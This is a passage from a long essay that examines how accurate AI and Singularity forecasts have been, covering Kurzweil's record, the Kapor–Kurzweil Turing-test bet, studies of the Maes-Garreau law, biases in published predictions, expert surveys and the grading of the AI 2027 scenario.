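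Yudkowsky criticised Kurzweil for a related reason in 2006, when he wrote that *The Singularity Is Near* contained "far, far too many details to be true". Two things can't be more likely to happen together than either is alone, yet added detail makes a story more convincing. He cited an experiment at a forecasting congress, where one group of professional analysts estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group gave a significantly higher probability to a suspension together with a Russian invasion of Poland. Kurzweil predicted that people would create AI by reverse-engineering the brain, which is necessarily less likely than people creating AI at all. If human-level AI arrives in 2029 from large neural networks trained on data, he will have predicted the date correctly but been largely wrong about the method.

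#### What he got right

Kurzweil foresaw light, wireless, portable computers and the growth of distance learning. In the 1980s he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did in 1997. In 1990 he wrote that portable computers would become gateways to international networks of information. Rennie pointed out that millions of French people were already using the online service Minitel, but few Americans had internet access then.

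Kurzweil's predictions about software were more accurate than those about hardware and biology. One of Armstrong's readers noted around 2020 that carbon-nanotube chips showed no sign of arriving, whereas speech recognition, live captions on glasses and everyday machine translation had all recently become practical. The reader thought nobody could have predicted these advances in 1999 by extrapolating from the translation and speech programs of the time. Kurzweil also correctly predicted that neural networks would be in wide use by 2019. His overall scores may therefore understate how reliable his date for human-level AI is, since that is a prediction about software.

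### AI in December 2026, measured against the definitions

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. He found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). AI also writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories.

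Yet the same generation of models falls short at ordinary office work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard it expects of its employees. It chose real tasks because benchmarks often include only work that is easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on benchmarks. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six newer or competing models met the employee standard. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

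Human-level AI has to match people across nearly all intellectual work, so consistent failure at tasks from one ordinary workplace, even one as small as Epoch, is enough to show that it has not arrived. A system that fails Epoch's standard can still do a great deal of useful work. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that the business professor Ethan Mollick called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". A jagged system is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

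| Definition | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A machine passes a Turing test | Met for short tests; undecided for the two-hour version in Kurzweil's bet |
| Human-level AI | Not met: the best models still fail at parts of ordinary professional work |
| Good's ultraintelligent machine | Not met: it has to surpass people at every intellectual activity |
| Vinge's greater-than-human intelligence | Not met in general, though AI has passed people in some fields |
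| An intelligence explosion | Not shown: AI speeds up AI research, but people still direct it |
| Kurzweil's Singularity of 2045 | Not met |
| Radical upheaval of human life | Not met |

Of the Singularity definitions, Vinge's comes closest to being met, because he counted people working closely with computers as a possible form of superhuman intelligence. A mathematician and an AI together proved a result that no mathematician had proved alone. But in notes for a talk, Vinge (2010) described creatures who surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension", and a partnership that excels at proofs does not meet that standard.

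The code-writing is the best evidence for an intelligence explosion, since Good's argument starts with machines that help design better machines. But it doesn't show that each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of similar size, which an explosion requires. A laboratory could have AI write all its code and still advance only as fast as people choose experiments or obtain chips. In his December interview, Altman too treated full self-improvement as still to come. According to Sanders, Altman also predicted nanobots, a space elevator and a cure for the common cold. Such inventions would be much closer to the upheaval the early forecasters described.

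Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 is closer to coming true than most people expected in 2005. The Riemann proof is far beyond what an ordinary person can do, and AI has three years left to become reliable at everything else. Success at mathematics does not guarantee that it will do so in time, because its remaining failures are in work where answers can't be checked automatically.

### The Kapor–Kurzweil bet

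Kurzweil bet Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass a Turing test by 2029, and the bet is still undecided. They made it through the Long Now Foundation, a non-profit that promotes long-term thinking, and the $20,000 at stake will go to a charity the winner chooses.

AI models have already passed shorter tests. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) used Turing's three-party format, in which a judge talks to a person and a machine and decides which is which. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) describes another study they ran that year, with 284 participants and five-minute rounds. Participants who knew more about language models, or used chatbots more often, were not consistently better at spotting the machine.

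*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) repeated the test in Finnish, which the researchers had expected to be harder for a model. Over 36 games, the judges identified the machine correctly 17 times, wrongly 16 times, and could not decide 3 times, so they did no better than chance. By contrast, when Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) followed Turing's instructions as closely as they could in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, only one participant mistook the model for a person. They called it premature to claim that a model had passed. Their result is evidence that strict rules make the test harder, but weaker evidence that current models would fail it, because they tested GPT-4, which dates from 2023.

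The bet's two-hour interviews give each judge much more time to look for slips in memory or consistency. Kurzweil lists two conditions for a pass. The computer has to convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank has to equal or beat that of at least two of the three human candidates.

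The ranking condition is hard to meet even for a perfect imitation, because the computer has to appear at least as human as most of the real people. Judges faced with a perfect imitation could only rank the candidates at random, and if each judge named the lowest-ranked candidate as the machine, the computer would pass a trial 56% of the time. Each session has at least three trials, but the rules don't specify how many the computer must pass. A perfect imitation would succeed in 92% of three-trial sessions if it had to pass only one trial, and in 18% if it had to pass all three. A committee with one member for each side and one neutral member has to settle the procedure, and its decision on this point could determine who wins.

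Kurzweil could also win before 2029, because either side can call an early session if it pays for it, although the foundation doesn't have to hold more than two before the final one. In 2014, when supporters of a chatbot named Eugene Goostman announced that it had passed the Turing test, Kurzweil tried it himself and found it lacking. He expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014).

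In 2025, forecasters thought Kurzweil would probably win his bet. In July, Manifold's market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* gave him a 60% chance, while Metaculus gave him 85%. Both figures predate the advances of 2026. A win would settle less than Kurzweil hoped when he made the bet, because people no longer agree that passing the test shows human-level intelligence. Rapaport (2026) notes in *Has AI Succeeded?* that some people think language models have passed and are therefore intelligent, some think they have passed without being intelligent, and others deny that they have passed.

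### What the forecasters said as the years went by

In January 2002, Clemmensen argued in a reply to Yudkowsky that if exponential change drives the Singularity, the evidence will not be obvious to most people until it is almost upon them. If so, a lack of obvious signs in 2005 would not have counted against his forecast of a Singularity in 2006. The same argument can defend any near date until that date passes, so Clemmensen deserves credit for naming a year.

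Yudkowsky abandoned his forecast because he found a flaw in his reasoning, before the years he had considered most likely had begun. He wrote in 2006 that he had learned about the psychology of biased judgement in 2003 and "had to throw out all my futurism from previous years and start over". He had also lost patience with predictions of when AI would arrive, and told his correspondent that it would be easier to build an AI than to get people to stop predicting.

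Vinge kept his dates and described what would count against them. In a talk, he said that the Singularity was "not at all a sure thing" (Vinge, 2005) and imagined a law under which the power of software grows only with the logarithm of the power of hardware. Every tenfold improvement in computers would then add the same fixed amount to what software can do. He said the symptoms would include the collapse of large software projects and demand for hardware falling behind Moore's law. The second symptom has not appeared, since AI companies have increased the computing they use for training far faster than Moore's law.

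Five years later, friends were asking Vinge whether the Singularity was on schedule. He answered that he still thought it was the most likely outcome for the relatively near future, barring a catastrophe, and that he stood by 2005 to 2030. That position was easy to hold in 2010, when the range had twenty years left. He also offered a nearer test, saying that the next few years would be "profoundly interesting" for applications such as driverless cars and machine translation. He added that if AI researchers fell short of their hopes, the remaining problems would be revealing.

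Kurzweil has not moved his main dates either. In September 2026 he still expected human-level AI around 2029 and the Singularity in 2045, as itmania.hu reported in *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026). His date for the Singularity was forty years away in 2005 and is nineteen years away now, so it does not fit the sceptics' common complaint that the Singularity is always the same number of years away. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, Quiggin (2026) returned in October to his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book and joked that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is twenty years away. The complaint does fit Kurzweil's predictions about life expectancy.

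## Who makes near forecasts, and how that skews the record

Most people who have thought about the Singularity have never published a date for it. The record comes from a minority who had some reason to publish one, and that reason may have affected the date they gave. Researchers have tried to measure this effect since 1993, but closer analysis of the data did not support two of the best-known findings, about forecasters' ages and expertise.

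### The Maes-Garreau law

Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some of her colleagues hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers (uploading). They did not know how to do this, but they expected a superhuman AI to work it out almost at once, so they only had to stay alive until someone built one. In 1993 Maes gave a talk in Linz, Austria, called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, she had looked for everyone who had publicly predicted uploading and found that each person's predicted date matched the year they would turn seventy.

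Nobody can check this, because Maes neither wrote up the talk nor kept the data. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, retold the story in 2007 in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, an essay on his website, The Technium. He generalised it into a law that favourable predictions about future technology mostly fall within the forecaster's lifetime. He named the law after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed the same hope.

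Kelly's law is weaker than what Maes reported, because it covers any date before the forecaster's death, while she found dates bunched at the end of people's lives. With a researcher's help, Kelly gathered all the Singularity predictions he could find and charted them against the forecasters' birth dates. Half of the predictions fell within the forecaster's lifetime, assuming that everyone lived to 100. That is short of the "most" in his law, even with such a generous lifespan. Under that assumption, a forty-year-old would fit the law with any date in the next sixty years, whereas Maes's cut-off of seventy would have allowed only thirty.

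Kelly's list was also poor. In an online discussion of the essay, one critic who knew the views of some people on the list found all of their entries misleading. The list gave 2004 for Bostrom, a year that had already passed, although he had spread his probability over the whole century and beyond. It gave 2005 for Yudkowsky, the first year of a range that ran to 2020. It gave 2070 for Minsky, though he had also said "5 to 500" years. Kurzweil's 2045 was his real date for the Singularity, but the date that matters to someone hoping not to die is when life-extending technology arrives, which he expected in the decade before.

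The critic was more worried about the people Kelly had left out. These included Turing and Good, who wrote before the word "Singularity" was in use, and people such as Stephen Hawking and the astronomer Martin Rees, who expected superintelligent machines eventually, but long after their own deaths. Someone who thinks the event is more than a century away has little reason to write about it now, so a search for striking pronouncements will mostly turn up short horizons. The critic suggested choosing living forecasters by some other criterion, such as knowledge of AI, and emailing them to ask what probability they would assign to different periods.

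### Ninety-five predictions

The Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), paid for a more systematic search. Its researchers Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter collected 257 statements about the future of AI, going back to the 1950s. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed the 95 that gave some kind of date for human-level AI. Those 95 are a small share of published predictions. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites a count of around 1,300 public predictions by 2018.

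Few of the 95 statements named a single year, so Armstrong reduced each one to a year by a set of rules:

- For a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down.
- If the forecaster gave a year with a 50% probability, he used that year.
- For a collection of expert opinions, he took the median expert's date.
- If the date was for superintelligence or for some partial form of AI, he used it unchanged.

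Under these rules, Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 becomes 2017. A forecast of "within thirty years" is harder to convert, because Armstrong had to judge from the context whether the author meant a range or a deadline. Vinge's 1993 forecast of this kind could therefore become either 2008 or 2023.

Thirty-four of the 95 predictions, or 36%, put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. A popular explanation is that forecasters prefer a date about twenty years away because it is close enough to make their work seem relevant, but too far off for anyone to call them wrong during their careers. Armstrong and Sotala considered the cluster only weak evidence of such a preference. Honest forecasts also have to peak somewhere, and the midpoint rule may have added to this peak by turning a range such as "in the next forty years" into a forecast of twenty. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed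 are more worrying, because they had put human-level AI about as far ahead as the rest and had been wrong.

The dataset also allowed a better test of the Maes-Garreau law. For 55 predictions, Armstrong and Sotala could estimate when the forecaster would die. Only 12 of the predicted dates, or 22%, fell within five years of the estimated death. If the dates had been spread evenly from thirty years before death to thirty years after, about 17% would have fallen in that window. Sotala also tested Kelly's looser version, assuming a lifespan of 80. Of 65 predictions, 31 put AI within the forecaster's lifetime and 34 did not. When he kept only each person's earliest prediction, 19 did and 27 did not.

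### The spreadsheet error

Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than non-experts. Among 62 "experts", 34% had chosen a date 16 to 25 years ahead, as had 39% of 33 "non-experts". The researchers took this similarity as a strong hint that both groups arrived at their dates in the same way.

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts found that the comparison was a mistake. The public spreadsheet had no column for expertise, but it had one for how each forecaster reached the prediction, with eight possible answers, including "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". The last label seems to have meant that the prediction relied on an expert's unexplained intuition, either the forecaster's own or someone else's. Exactly 62 entries carried that label. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread the column.

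An AI researcher who gave an argument could therefore count as a non-expert, and a journalist who quoted a researcher could count as an expert. Goertzel was among the non-experts. Kurzweil, Moravec, Good, Brooks and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber were each in both groups, because the dataset had several entries for each of them. The paper had really shown that predictions look much the same whether or not they rest on "expert authority". Grace did not find this surprising, since Kurzweil's date hardly depends on whether he mentions his hardware curves when he gives it.

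The error does not affect the cluster at 16 to 25 years or the test of the Maes-Garreau law, because neither used the column. The paper's theoretical reasons for doubting experts also remain. Experts tend to become accurate when they quickly find out whether they were right, and nobody has had such feedback on the date of human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala added that people are fairly good at predicting how long hard work will take but poor at predicting insights. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, which they thought probably would not be proved soon because it had been open for so long, and which Alpöge and Claude proved fourteen years later.

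Armstrong then re-sorted the predictions using AI Impacts' groups, which separated researchers who work directly on AGI from those who work on other parts of AI.

| Group | Predictions 10–25 years ahead | Predictions more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All groups | 36% | 22% |

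These groups do look different. They are also tiny: with only 13 AGI researchers in the edited data, 54% is seven people.

### The same data after cleaning

According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the editors removed duplicates, survey results that the original dataset had entered as one person's prediction, and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years. After a few additions, the edited version had 65 predictions.

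AI Impacts and Armstrong also read the statements differently. Under Armstrong's rules, "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could end up fifty years apart, though the speakers probably meant nearly the same thing. AI Impacts instead took up to two dates from each statement, one when it implied human-level AI was more likely than not and one when it implied human-level AI was less likely than not. "Not by 2080" gives only the second. The median dates were 2037 and 2033, compared with 2030 under Armstrong's rules, so the choice of method alone moved the typical date by several years.

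Forecasters' ages had almost nothing to do with how soon they expected AI. The correlation between age and predicted delay was −0.017. It would be close to −1 if people expected AI at the end of their own lives, because each extra year of age would leave one year less to wait. In October 2001, a member of the Extropians list suggested that young people might expect faster change. But Clemmensen, as Yudkowsky noted, was in his fifties and expected the Singularity sooner than Yudkowsky, who was 22, and neither man's date was near the end of his life.

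The law may still hold for other technologies. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* points out that uploading or a Singularity might save a forecaster from death, whereas human-level AI would not do so directly. Wishful thinking should therefore be strongest in forecasts of uploading, which is what Maes studied. Kurzweil's record fits this, though one man's record is weak evidence. He kept his dates for AI but postponed his life-expectancy milestone from 2011, when he turned 63, to 2029, when he will turn 81.

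#### Builders and bystanders

A forecaster's line of work made far more difference than age. Among predictions made since 2000, AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives median dates of 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers and 2101 for people outside both AI and futurism. The gap between AGI researchers and the rest of the field was about five years for the most optimistic members of each group and at least sixty for the least optimistic. About 85% of AGI researchers expected human-level AI sooner than the median AI researcher did, according to AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*

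AGI researchers may forecast nearer dates than other people because optimists choose the field. Suppose people's guesses form a bell curve centred on forty years, with a standard deviation of twenty, and only those who guess less than forty enter the field. The average guess inside the field will be 24 years, even though nobody has exaggerated. Researchers may also underestimate how long their own projects will take, as people generally do. Or they may be right, because they know something that others don't.

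The data aren't enough to separate these explanations, so AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* treats the gaps between the groups as a rough upper limit on the bias: about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several more between AI researchers and everyone else. Some of each gap presumably comes from outsiders being too pessimistic. A survey by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute also provides some evidence against a large bias, because computer scientists and other academics gave similar answers. But everyone surveyed was attending a conference on AGI, so the academics from other fields were not typical of their colleagues.

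#### Volunteered dates and requested dates

People who volunteer a date tend to name an earlier one than similar people who answer a survey. AI Impacts compared seven sets of survey answers with public statements from similar groups. The Bainbridge survey's median of 2085 was 23 years later than the statements. Answers from AI researchers interviewed by the blogger Alexander Kruel were 11 years later, and those from participants at a 2009 conference on AGI were seven years later. Answers from the AGI researchers Kruel interviewed were two years earlier than the statements, and the other three surveys, including Klein's and AI@50, fell within the statements' range. The matching was rough, and AI Impacts puts the overall difference at about a decade or somewhat less.

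AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons for the difference. People like to say things that others don't already believe, and publishers like alarming claims. People who expect human-level AI in ten years also worry about it more than people who expect it in a hundred, so they talk about it more. A survey reduces these effects because it takes little effort to answer, is usually anonymous, and reaches people who had not planned to speak publicly.

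Another reason is that collections of forecasts can miss people who doubt the early dates. Kapor and Kurzweil took opposite sides of the same bet about 2029, yet the original dataset contained a prediction from Kurzweil and none from Kapor. Careful editing can add Kapor's prediction, but it can't recover forecasts that authors never wrote down. Suppose ten authors each write a book about life in 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of this century. Those who expect it before 2050 will describe it, but the others will probably leave it out, so a collector who reads all ten books will find only early dates.

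### Incentives for early and late dates

An early date helps raise money and attract recruits. Yudkowsky once wrote that with a hundred million dollars a year, he would have a reasonable chance of bringing about the Singularity by 2005. Voss, who gave the shortest horizons of the 2000s, was running a company trying to build the technology.

Heads of AI companies are in the same position today, with far more money involved. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, warns that they want to promote their work and raise funds, and that people who were not optimistic about AI would not hold these jobs. But it also notes that they see the next generation of systems before the public does, and that they have been among the most accurate forecasters of recent progress, though still too optimistic. Its guess is that progress will be slower than they expect, "but maybe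 only by a few years".

Forecasters who choose an early date also risk being proved wrong in public. Yudkowsky admitted in 2001 that he did not want to look foolish, since that could make it harder to gather support for his causes. Forecasters who need supporters therefore have a reason to choose an early date, but also a reason to avoid one that will soon pass. Yudkowsky's own forecast failed, but he may have been right that some people choose late dates to avoid embarrassment.

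Many older AI researchers had another reason to keep quiet. The field had promised a great deal in the early 1980s, and funding collapsed when the products disappointed. People who had lived through this often treated public predictions as taboo because they feared raising expectations again and harming the field. Others pushed their dates further out. One reader of Armstrong's chart noticed hardly any predictions between about 1978 and 1994. Nobody knows what the silent researchers would have said, but they were probably less optimistic than the people who kept publishing dates.

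### How to correct for the skew

Applying both adjustments suggested by the figures above to a single forecast would be a serious overcorrection. If the founder of an AI company volunteers that human-level AI is five years away, adding a decade because the founder volunteered the date and two more because the founder works on AGI would give 35 years. The two adjustments overlap, since optimists entering the field are one reason public statements run early. The two decades are also an upper limit, and would shrink to zero if AGI researchers were simply better informed.

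Those gaps come from forecasts that typically looked about thirty years ahead, and nearly all of them predate the current methods of building AI. If similar people say thirty years in public and forty in a survey, the survey answer is a third longer. Lengthening the founder's five years by a third gives a little under seven. Nobody has tested whether the bias shrinks in proportion to the horizon, but a proportional adjustment is more plausible than adding a fixed ten years, and it roughly agrees with the "few years" that 80,000 Hours suggests.

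How much weight a forecast deserves depends partly on how it entered the record. If a journalist asked a hundred researchers and printed the three most dramatic answers, the other 97 matter more. A survey's median deserves more weight than a collection of quotations, unless the survey went only to people who work on AGI. If a forecast was one side of a bet or debate, the other side made a forecast too.

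Agreement among forecasters is weaker evidence than it seems. *Timelines to Transformative AI* found that most recent median forecasts fell 10 to 40 years ahead, but warned that this clustering might partly reflect an information cascade, in which people adjust their views to match forecasts they have already heard. It is better to count separate lines of reasoning than individual forecasts, which means counting Kurzweil's repeated predictions as one.

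Armstrong and Sotala suggest that non-experts test a forecast's argument by imagining the same words coming from the Archbishop of Canterbury or Warren Buffett. If the argument no longer convinces them, they were relying on the speaker's reputation. The reputation of an AI company's head may deserve some weight, because that person knows about unreleased systems, but readers should still know how much of the case depends on it.

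None of this makes a reader's own guess more accurate. One commenter on Armstrong's results objected that people who distrust the experts usually end up trusting whatever they already believed, and said they should instead widen the range in both directions. For the founder's five years, that means taking two years seriously as well as ten or twenty.

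## How accurate five-to-ten-year forecasts have been

Forecasters have usually predicted AI transformations, such as human-level AI or the end of a profession, too early, but they have recently predicted particular AI abilities, such as a score on a mathematics test, too late, in one case by almost thirty years. Most of the evidence comes from forecasts that looked either a few years or several decades ahead, so there is less evidence about the accuracy of five-to-ten-year forecasts.

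### Reviews of futurists

Luu wanted to know how far to trust predictions about problems ten to fifty years away. Hardly anyone who makes such predictions today has a long enough record to check, so Luu examined which methods had worked for older futurists. Luu took the names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing people for their successes, and found that they all had poor records. The best score was Patrick Dixon's 10%. John Naisbitt and Alvin Toffler had mostly written too vaguely to score, though Toffler often predicted that a trend would continue shortly before it stopped.

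The people who did better knew their subject in detail and had learned from earlier mistakes. The programmer Steve Yegge, who had worked at Amazon and Google, got 50%. Microsoft's early leaders gave few clear dates but were very good at judging which technologies would matter. Luu picked these people from memory and admits that this could bias the comparison. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, mostly by betting against other people's extreme predictions. A perfect score of that kind takes less skill than it seems to, because anyone who predicted each January that the Singularity would not come that year would also have been right every time.

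Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who has argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, reached a more favourable verdict in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. The economist Tyler Cowen had asked how good past thinkers had been at predicting the future, leaving aside those who are famous for getting something right. In response, Karnofsky looked at the "Big Three" of science fiction, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. They had made many detailed predictions that did not seem obvious at the time, often for fifty or more years ahead. Karnofsky thought their record looked fine for non-specialists who had given the matter only some reasonable thought. He expected today's AI forecasts to do better because people put much more work into them.

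Luu disagreed, and also took futurists' poor record as evidence against today's long-range forecasts. The dispute is partly about how to grade predictions. According to *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, a reply to Luu, Karnofsky relied on two earlier analyses for his view that Kurzweil was "fine" to "mediocre", whereas Luu graded a different list of predictions and scored Kurzweil far lower. The dispute is also about what counts as a good record. Getting a third of one's surprising fifty-year predictions right is remarkable, but a reader who acts on all of them will usually be wrong.

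Neither review has much on ten-year forecasts in particular. The closest evidence is that the volunteers who graded Kurzweil's predictions found them less accurate at twenty years than at ten. Luu's explanation for Kurzweil's failures is more useful for judging new forecasts. Luu thinks Kurzweil looked at the shape of a curve and paid little attention to what was producing it. When chip speeds were growing unusually fast around 2000, Kurzweil took this as the start of a permanent acceleration. Luu remembers that semiconductor engineers generally expected the spurt to be temporary, and that undergraduate courses covered the reasons.

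### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, collected probabilities from 169 people in 2022. Some were experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics. Others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events. They answered 172 questions, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 whose outcomes are now known. Both groups badly underestimated AI:

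| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

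On the Olympiad question the log score is 3.8 for the superforecasters and 2.5 for the experts, against 0.69 for a forecast of 50%.

The same people were too optimistic about green technology. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. The superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and the experts 60 times as much. So the participants were not pessimistic about technology in general, and moving all their forecasts earlier would not correct their errors.

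Across all the questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend will continue. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events or slowly changing quantities. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts and may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

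The rule continued one measured quantity for two or three years. Kurzweil also extrapolated trends, but he assumed they would speed up, continued them for decades, and then drew conclusions about other things, such as human life expectancy. The rule's success therefore may not vindicate his forecasts.

### How surveyed researchers changed their dates

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It asks them when unaided machines will outperform people at every task, assuming nothing seriously disrupts science.

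| Survey | Respondents | Even odds by | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |

The forecast date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) described the forecast as about eight years shorter, but six of those years had passed since 2016. The date then moved by more than a decade in one year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI Impacts surveyed another 1,580 researchers in 2024, and the title of its report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, includes the words "sooner than we thought".

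Estimates in such surveys have not always moved earlier, although *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes "a consistent shift toward earlier estimates". The review starts with Müller and Bostrom's poll, which put even odds at about 2040 to 2050, earlier than the 2016 survey did. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that when a different team asked some of the 2016 respondents again in 2019, their combined date moved later, from 2062 to 2076. Researchers whom the team contacted for the first time said 2060, so their answers alone would have suggested that opinion was stable.

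The wording of the question matters even more. AI Impacts also asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation fully. In 2023 the surveyed researchers gave even odds by 2116, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 69 years later than their date for machines that outperform people at every task. The gap makes little sense, because an occupation consists of tasks. Most respondents probably had no settled view and answered with whatever the question brought to mind.

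By comparison, the choice of statistical method makes only a small difference. Each respondent gives a few pairs of years and probabilities, and analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement. For example, the 2016 result is 2061 in AI Impacts' account and 2058 in *Forecasting AI Progress*. That three-year difference is far too small to explain the change between 2022 and 2023.

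It is too early to judge whether these even-odds dates are right. The 2023 respondents also gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2027, so part of their forecast can be checked soon, though they thought it would probably not arrive by then.

### Mathematical breakthroughs

The surveys also ask about narrower achievements, and one of these has now happened. In December 2024 the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Within two years of the forecast, OpenAI had published an AI solution to the one about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, and Alpöge and Claude had proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November.

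A panel with more time to think did only slightly better. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys 339 experts from industry, universities and policy every month. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the problems by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. A 10% forecast gets a log score of 2.3 if the event happens. The experts disagreed widely, and a quarter of them put the chance by 2030 at 50% or higher.

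Metaculus' stricter question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), would still be open because it requires an AI that works independently and a proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. In mid-2026 the median forecast among its 17 forecasters was December 2035. Alpöge guided Claude's approach, so the Riemann proof might not count even after a journal publishes it. The strict resolution criteria therefore explain part of the gap between 2026 and the median date.

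Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the expert panel, gave the event only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviews his own and other people's errors. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems with known answers. Most forecasts were lower, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, also well above the average forecast, and AI reached 53% by the end of 2025.

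He gives two reasons that also apply to other forecasts. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he did not know whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also misread percentages. After a score doubles from 2% to 4%, the same amount of progress may double it again to 8%, but a forecaster who thinks in percentage points will expect 6%.

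These misses are weaker evidence than their number suggests. If AI progress sped up unexpectedly for one reason, forecasts about Olympiad medals, programming tests and open problems would all fail together. The misses show that most forecasters failed to anticipate one acceleration, not that forecasters always expect AI abilities too late. If progress slows, the next set of forecasts could predict abilities too early.

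### Grading "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario of the near future, with figures for revenue, computing power and benchmark scores. In it, AI takes over all the programming at a leading company in 2027 and becomes superintelligent before the end of the year. When the team published the scenario, they called 2027 their most likely year, but their medians were later, so they thought there was less than a 50% chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

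The team, now the AI Futures Project, graded its predictions for 2025 by comparing how fast each quantity changed with how fast it changed in the story. A multiplier of 1 means the quantity changed as fast as predicted, and 0.5 means it changed half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion in April 2025, and the story had a company worth $500 billion in June. OpenAI reached that value in October, so the rise took six months instead of two, about a third of the predicted pace.

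AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the overall pace at about 65%. Some of the main results were:

- The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, should have risen from 72% to 85% by the middle of the year. It reached 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annual revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the story.
- AI had sped up AI research less than expected, mainly because the team decided that its estimate for the beginning of 2025 had been too high.
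- The leading American companies were within about two months of one another, while the story gave the leader an advantage of three to nine months.

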